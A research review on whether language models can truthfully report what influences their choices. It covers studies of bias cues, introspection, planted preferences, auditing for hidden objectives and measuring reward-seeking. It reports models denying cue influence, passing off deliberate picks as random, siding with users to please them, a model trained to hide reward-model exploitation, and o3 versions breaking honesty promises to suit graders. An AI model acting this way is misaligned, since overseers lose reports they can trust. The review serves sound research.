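A model may leave an influence out of its reasoning because nobody asked about it. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models about such influences. The models chose which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old ones, with added cues such as a survey result or the user's own preference. Each cue had two versions, one favoring each group. Cues shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average, though 17.7% of the statistically significant shifts went against the cue.

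The researchers then asked models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them, and whether it had worked. They focused on cues that had backfired in this task and in a test of social stereotypes. In 78% of these trials, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Most of these trials came from GPT-5.2. Cues seldom backfired on DeepSeek's model, but when they did, it usually admitted that the cue had pushed it the other way.

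The 78% figure overstates how often the denials were wrong. Suppose a cue in favour of old people raises the share of choices for the young from 50% to 65%. Of 100 choices made after the cue, 65 favour the young, but about 50 of those might have done so without the cue. A denial may therefore be right in any one trial, but if the model denies the influence in all 100, some of its denials must be wrong.

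### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A user who suspects an influence can tell the model to disregard it. Christian and Mazor tested this on GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and a ninth "blind" version that mentioned neither race nor gender.

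The researchers measured each answer by the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". The average distance between ordinary and blind answers was 1.34 for one model and 3.85 for the other. A shift of 1.34 would move a model from a 50% chance of saying yes to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would move it to 98%. Some of the difference was systematic, since both models favoured Black applicants.

Christian and Mazor then told the models not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to answer as they would have without knowing either. In another condition, they put a redacted version of the scenario into the conversation and told the models to consider only that version.

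| Instruction | Qwen: distance from blind answer | GPT-4.1: distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only the redacted version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The first three instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black applicants. Qwen's preference for women persisted and grew slightly under two of the instructions. The redacted version removed any detectable difference between groups. But every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones.

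Both results can hold because an instruction can change the answers for every group. If it makes a model more likely to say yes to everyone, the answers for different groups may become more similar while each moves further from what the model would have said without knowing race or gender. Several of the instructions did make the models more likely to say yes, so some of the added distance may reflect the wording of the instructions rather than a failure to ignore race and gender.

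In some scenarios the bias reversed. GPT-4.1 favoured men for a scholarship, whatever their race, but favoured women when it had to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. Qwen favoured women for the same scholarship until the researchers told it not to discriminate, and then it favoured men. This resembles the overcorrection that Wilson and Brekke described in people.

The user's own interests were even harder for the models to ignore. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and included both sides' accounts in every prompt. They varied only which account came first and which one the user claimed as "my side". Calling an account the user's own raised support for it by 16.10 on the same logarithmic scale for Qwen and by 9.34 for GPT-4.1. No instruction brought Qwen's figure below 11. Two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias, but telling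 it not to be sycophantic (not to side with users just to please them) biased it against the user by 5.94.

Instructions work better against some biases than others. In *CogBias* (2026), instructions made three models much less sensitive to the position of an answer but slightly less accurate on judgement problems. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that telling models to be neutral and unbiased left their preference for themselves unchanged in five of six studies. Betley and colleagues found that two coding agents gave higher marks to answers labelled as the work of more capable models. Asking the agents for fair marks removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

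### Consulting a copy that never saw the information

Christian and Mazor next gave each model a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of itself. The copy saw only what the model put in the question. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. They almost never used it when told only not to discriminate. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to its copy, but in up to a third of its questions it revealed the gender with "he" or "she". Qwen did so in most of its questions.

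To test how much a properly blind copy could help, the researchers wrote the redacted questions themselves and gave the copy's answers to both models, which usually adopted them. The models' decisions no longer detectably favoured any group, and were closer to the blind answers than they had been with no instruction. This success depended on the researchers doing the redaction and choosing decisions where a fair answer ignores race and gender.

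In the disputes, the copy read about "Person D" and "Person Q" and couldn't tell which was the user. Consulting it greatly reduced the bias towards the user but didn't remove it. GPT-4.1 followed its copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But the words "my side" were still in the conversation and may have affected the answer as before. Either way, anyone who reads the exchange can see when the model overruled its copy.

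No person can do this. The interviewer can't pass her notes to a version of herself who never heard the accent. Her colleague could read a transcript, but he would give his own judgement, not hers. She could have marked the transcript before she met the candidate, but after the interview she has already heard the accent. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight showing that people misjudge what they would have thought before they learned a fact, even when researchers warn them about the error or pay them to pretend they don't know.

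Within a conversation, a model is in much the same position as the interviewer, because everything in the conversation can affect its next word. But conversations normally don't change its weights, so a new conversation runs the same model without the information.

### Models' ratings of themselves

No published study appears to have tested directly for a bias blind spot in models by asking them to rate their own susceptibility to bias and that of other models. Bentley, Evans and Naughtin (2025) came close in *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us*. They asked models and people to rate other people, and found that both rated those with less education, wealth and status more negatively, the models more so. The human participants were also less aware of the likelihood of this bias in AI than in themselves, whereas people usually see more bias in other humans than in themselves.

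In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) had seven models rate "a human" and "an AI system" on eight qualities. The qualities didn't include proneness to bias, and no model rated itself. Tian found no clear difference in how reliable or trustworthy the models rated humans and AI systems.

There is better evidence that models judge their own conduct leniently. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports that ten leading models rated an action as less risky when they believed they had just taken it than when they believed another model had. For example, after the researchers forced them to click a phishing link, they rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. This gap between self and other concerns the risk of an action, not what influenced the model.

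Researchers could easily test models for a bias blind spot directly. They could ask ten models to each rate themselves and the other nine for susceptibility to anchoring, then measure how far an anchor moves each one. As with the students who rated their classmates, accurate ratings would produce no average gap between how models rate themselves and how they rate the others. A gap might only show that developers had taught their models to speak modestly or confidently about themselves.

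Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models can pass tests that ask about social bias openly and still show it in indirect tests. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises their results. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between social groups, GPT-4 gave that as its answer 98% of the time. Yet indirect tests across eight models found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, and GPT-4 mostly failed to identify the bias in its own outputs.

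In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that alignment training, the fine-tuning meant to make models behave as people want, teaches a model to state the unbiased answer without removing the association that drives its decisions. This would explain why models that praise African Americans when asked directly have assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs. However, outside researchers seldom have the saved versions of leading models needed to compare behaviour before and after this training, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to provide them.

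### Unmentioned and concealed influences

A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that it includes everything that affected the answer. The word "Anthropic" in a prompt can change the probabilities of the words that follow without the model representing that this happened. Scholten and colleagues argue that models have no process for monitoring their own inferences and correcting for bad sources. If so, a model that omits an influence may not be concealing it.

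A model would have to represent an influence and leave it out to mislead in order to conceal it. Young sees signs of suppression in the difference between models' reasoning and their final answers. Words connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. But a final answer to an exam question normally gives reasons for the chosen option and leaves out how the writer arrived at it, so the difference doesn't show an intention to deceive.

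Betley and colleagues found stronger evidence when they asked models to break a tie between two leisure activities at random. Models tended to pick the activity they had elsewhere said they preferred. In some cases the summary of a model's reasoning showed it choosing that activity on purpose, while its reply to the user presented the choice as random. The giraffe estimates are harder to classify. A model that keeps revising its number until the good cause wins, and calls each number honest, could be misleading the user or doing what people do when they reason towards a conclusion they like.

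These experiments mostly concern influences in the prompt, which the model can find by rereading. The prompt doesn't record what training rewarded, so how often a model names hints doesn't establish whether it can describe its lasting goals correctly. Consulting a blind copy doesn't help with goals either, because although the copy lacks what the conversation revealed, it has the same weights and therefore any goal that training stored in them.

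The leaning towards good causes or Anthropic is more like a goal, since nothing in the prompt asks for it. But Betley and colleagues inferred these values largely from the same answers the values are supposed to explain, and they don't claim that the models pursue them in other situations. A model that skews one forecast in Anthropic's favour may have no general aim of helping the company.

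## Whether models can report dispositions that training gave them

To test whether a model can describe a tendency that came from training, researchers train the tendency into it themselves, so they know the right answer. They fine-tune the model on examples of some behaviour, such as taking risky bets, without describing that behaviour in words. Then they ask the model about itself in a new conversation and compare its answer with what it does.

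The training examples never describe the behaviour, so the model can't repeat a description from them, and in a new conversation it can't infer the answer from its earlier bets. The most careful experiments also choose the preference at random, so that the model can't guess it from general knowledge.

### Preferences that researchers planted

Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues used this design in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models to have particular tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk, and the models could often say which tendency they had. Models trained to write insecure code also said that their code was insecure. Models did worse at reporting hidden triggers, which are cues that switch on a behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. They could sometimes tell that they had a trigger, but by default they couldn't say what it was.

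Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences that were more detailed. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed in the same five features each time, and the researchers gave every character a random weight from −100 to 100 for each feature. The character takes the option with the higher score:

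score = sum of (weight × amount of the feature).

Suppose Macbeth gives size a weight of 20 and ceiling height a weight of −60, and two flats are otherwise equal. On a scale from 0 to 1, a large flat with high ceilings might have 0.9 for size and 0.8 for height, so it scores 18 − 48 = −30. A small flat with low ceilings (0.3 and 0.2) scores 6 − 12 = −6, so Macbeth chooses the small one. Nobody would predict this choice from what people generally want in a flat.

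The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the planted weights, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each feature.

| Source of the reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
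|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never saw the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The numbers are correlations between the reported weights and those that the trained models used. With a correlation of 0.54, the reports contained real information but were often wrong. By a rough calculation that assumes the weights follow a bell curve, a model with this accuracy would get the direction of a preference wrong about a third of the time, for instance by saying that Macbeth likes high ceilings when it chooses as if he dislikes them.

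For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports about half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Across 100 new characters of this kind, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result for people, from Morris and colleagues' study of choices between homes, is only a little higher.

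Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. The training may have separately taught them to describe the characters correctly. The preferences also belong to characters the models play, so knowing what Macbeth wants in a flat may be more like knowing a fact about Macbeth than knowing one's own goals.

### Accurate reports can lag behind behaviour

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on open-weight Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose as the characters would, but only the largest began to describe its new preferences with any accuracy. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models tended to report the opposite of what they did, which the researchers can't explain.

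They then tuned the training of the largest model and compared versions saved at different points.

| Training steps | Choices against planted weights | Reports against choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had no training in describing itself, but its reports about itself went from poor to good while its choices improved only slightly. Testing only its choices would have given little reason to trust one version's reports more than the other's.

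Atkinson and colleagues propose an explanation based on where the model stores a preference. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 64 in this model, each working on the results of the layers before it. Fine-tuning had added small changes to every layer, and the researchers removed those changes a few layers at a time to see when the choices and reports got worse. The preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the version that described them well. Perhaps the model's existing machinery for putting preferences into words operates at a certain depth. A preference stored beyond that depth could still affect the choice but would arrive too late to affect the description.

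To test this, they took a 40-layer model that couldn't describe its preferences after ordinary fine-tuning, and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its descriptions became much more accurate. They also built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how well they described their choices. In the accurate models, the changes that mattered most for choosing and for describing were both concentrated around layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the changes that mattered most for describing still peaked at layer 38, but those that mattered most for choosing peaked at layer 49.

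A developer might hope to use such a difference to check a model's account of itself without knowing the right answer. For now, it distinguishes groups of models better than individual models, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap. A Gemma model of similar size learned to report accurately without the delay. In a single run in which the Qwen model could reason before answering, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, perhaps because it could try out some choices first.

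### Whether an outsider could give the same answer

Song and colleagues' stricter definition of introspection requires privileged access, a way to learn facts about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Felix Binder and colleagues looked for privileged access by having models predict their own behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, a model fine-tuned for the task predicted its own responses better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour.

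A model could report such a disposition by working out its response and then describing some feature of it. That would usefully tell a listener what the model is going to do, but not why. Another difficulty, described in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), is that two models may differ in their training data and in how they learn, so each may predict itself best simply because it resembles itself. A woman might predict her identical twin's choices better than a stranger could, without any access to her twin's mind. The same study compared models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they gave those sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

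Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models seemed to read their own internal activity. In one, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France is given evidence that the capital is Rome. Earlier researchers had sorted such cases into three groups by how strongly the model internally represented each answer. The model was given some sorted examples and then had to sort new ones.

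Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that received only the model's starting representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome". When the task concerned the strength of the true answer, the classifiers for a Llama model were right 50% of the time, compared with 46% for the model itself. For a Gemma model, the figures were 57% and 48%. The researchers suspect that much of the answer can be predicted from how common the words are. In another task, they replaced the internal measure with an arbitrary one unrelated to the meaning of the text, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer.

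This criticism doesn't apply to Macbeth's flats, because nothing in the question reveals his random weights. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment had strong controls, but point out that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring their decisions as they made them. A listener could still rely on reports drawn from stored knowledge, as long as that knowledge changes whenever the preference changes.

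### Noticing a concept that researchers inserted

Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on an internal state by changing that state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four criteria for such a report.

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** a different internal state would have produced a different report.
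- **Internality:** the state affects the report from inside the model, not through text that the model has already written and could read.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers something about its state before putting it into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the most likely next word. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an unexpected thought, which it can't answer just by saying the word. He regards this as indirect evidence and says he did not demonstrate the representation itself.

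To insert a concept such as dust, he recorded the model's internal activity when someone asked about dust and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while it answered. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had used the word. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one.

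In one failure, after Lindsey inserted the concept "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the reply that denied it. The model also did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. A user who asks a model about unknown goals is in a similar position, because she can't tell it what to look for.

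Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking about motives. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but if he also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier internal activity, it tended to accept the word as its own. It apparently judged its intention partly from that earlier activity, not only by rereading the text. It could also be misled into claiming an intention that Lindsey had supplied, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended a choice they hadn't made.

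Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the insertion experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected an insertion in up to 54% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in up to 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest figures were 32% and 13%. In a total of 80 trials without an insertion, neither model reported one.

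The wrong guesses had little to do with the inserted concept. Three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that when a model does name the right concept, it is because the inserted pattern also makes it more likely to talk about that concept. In support of this, correct naming fell sharply when they turned the pattern off before the model began its reply. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's picture of people, who may sense that something has happened and then make up an account of what it was.

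Even Qwen's reports of detecting an insertion are somewhat noisy. At one setting where it detected insertions well, an insertion also led it to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect an inserted thought more often than that, so a general readiness to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

Singh and colleagues tested what the models detect. In some trials, they inserted nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Models that could tell insertions from ordinary trials often reported insertions in these trials too. They still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, so they may have been responding to anything unusual.

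*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* takes a different view, counting the detection of an internally caused oddity as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Its experiments keep the text identical and ask the model which of ten words the researchers have tampered with, if any. Three models found the right word in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the words. In each model, one group of components helped determine whether it reported a change, and another helped determine which word it chose. When the researchers reset the first group to its undisturbed state, the models tended to answer "none", even though the second group still carried information about which word had been tampered with. A model can therefore fail to report a change even when it contains the information needed to report it correctly.

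The information may also be present long before a model can use it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity on one of nine sentences. Early in training, a simple classifier reading this activity identified the altered sentence 98% of the time, while the model itself answered at chance (11%). By the end of training, the figures were 99% and 90%. But the classifier also beat chance on untrained networks with random weights. An inserted change evidently leaves an easily found trace, so locating it may require very little self-knowledge.

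A goal from training is unlikely to stand out from the model's normal activity the way an inserted concept does, because it has been part of that activity in every conversation since training ended. A model that is good at noticing anomalies could therefore still miss the goal.

### Training models to report their own states

If models describe themselves poorly, developers could train them to do better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning taught models to detect up to 95.5% of insertions without false alarms and to name 71.2% of the inserted concepts, including ones not used in training.

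However, a model can score well without detecting the state it reports. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report the activity of a single internal unit while they read a text. On new text, the reports agreed closely with the true values. The researchers then set the unit to a different value and asked again. For many units, especially those in later layers, the reports did not reflect the change. The models had learned to predict the unit's usual activity from other information. Similarly, a runner who estimates her pulse from her speed would usually be about right, but she wouldn't notice if a drug slowed her heart.

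This is the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett warned about, and it can be reduced. When Tang and colleagues altered the unit's value during training and rewarded the model for reporting the altered value, the model's reports began to follow the unit itself. The reports also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, even when the unit was not altered. But the skill didn't carry over to units or layers left out of the training. Developers could use this method on goals only if they could measure and alter a goal, and then they would have less need to ask the model about it.

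### Goals that a model has reason not to state

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. This is a harder case than a disposition the model has no reason to hide. Four teams then investigated the model, and three uncovered the hidden objective, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues. The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it.

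The teams weren't told the objective, but the organisers knew it and could confirm when a team had found it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that nobody can do this for an ordinary model, so auditors who find nothing more can't be sure they have caught everything.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a goal that nobody had planted and measured it from behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader (whatever process scores its work) rewards. To tell such a model from one that follows its developers, they needed a case in which the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

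The researchers could have written a conflict between the two into the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its answer looked loyal to users but was meant to please the graders.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership preferred finishing the task at any cost. The documents did not describe how AI models behaved, because a model might have imitated that behavior.

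The documents had to give the two parties conflicting wishes. When the documents described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that finished the task no matter what might have been trying to serve its developers.

Both copies next faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The measure is

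rate of broken promises when the grader rewards completion − rate when it rewards honesty.

The researchers applied this to two saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run that didn't include safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

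The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, while the way they resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. When the researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, it correctly identified that party.

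The invented documents may have changed more than beliefs. Both sets made the earlier version break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The saved versions also aren't the o3 that OpenAI released, and the results cover mainly coding tasks. The measure can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

In other tests of the same two versions, the models wrote about what the grader wanted in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to suit the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted to suit the grader without mentioning in its reasoning what the grader wanted. Anyone who relied on what these models wrote would have underestimated the tendency.

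### From planted preferences to unplanned goals

Nobody planted the preferences about Jean Valjean's cereal, but the results don't establish that models can report preferences that arise unplanned. A model could use the same common sense to choose a plausible cereal for him and to describe a plausible taste. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this is why most of their models gave fairly accurate reports even before fine-tuning. Common sense is least helpful for reporting the goals that worry people most, because nobody would expect those goals.

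The questions in these experiments also contain most of the answer. When researchers ask how much weight Macbeth gives to ceiling height, the model doesn't have to discover that ceiling height matters. A developer who suspects reward-seeking can likewise ask how much weight the model gives to the grader, but she can't ask about goals she hasn't thought of.

Atkinson and colleagues' model acted on its preferences long before it could describe them. If unplanned goals develop the same way, a model could finish training with a goal it acts on but can't yet report. Ordinary fine-tuning also teaches a model what to say about itself, whereas these experiments instilled a preference and largely left the model's habits of self-description alone.

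Larger models may do better. In both model families that Atkinson and colleagues tested, only the largest model accurately reported planted preferences, and the leading models of late 2026 are more capable than any described here. But better self-knowledge doesn't guarantee more candour. Lindsey notes that a model that can introspect might also be better at deceiving people, since it could identify what it had to hide.

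Researchers could test self-reports of an unplanned goal by adding a question to Højmark and colleagues' experiment. At each stage of training, they could ask both copies how much the grader's wishes affect what they do. If models can report the tendency, their answers should change as it grows. The researchers would also need to tell one copy that graders reward admitting to the tendency and the other that graders reward denying it. If only the first copy admitted to it, the admission would be little more informative than the denial, but the difference between the two answers would be a sign of reward-seeking.
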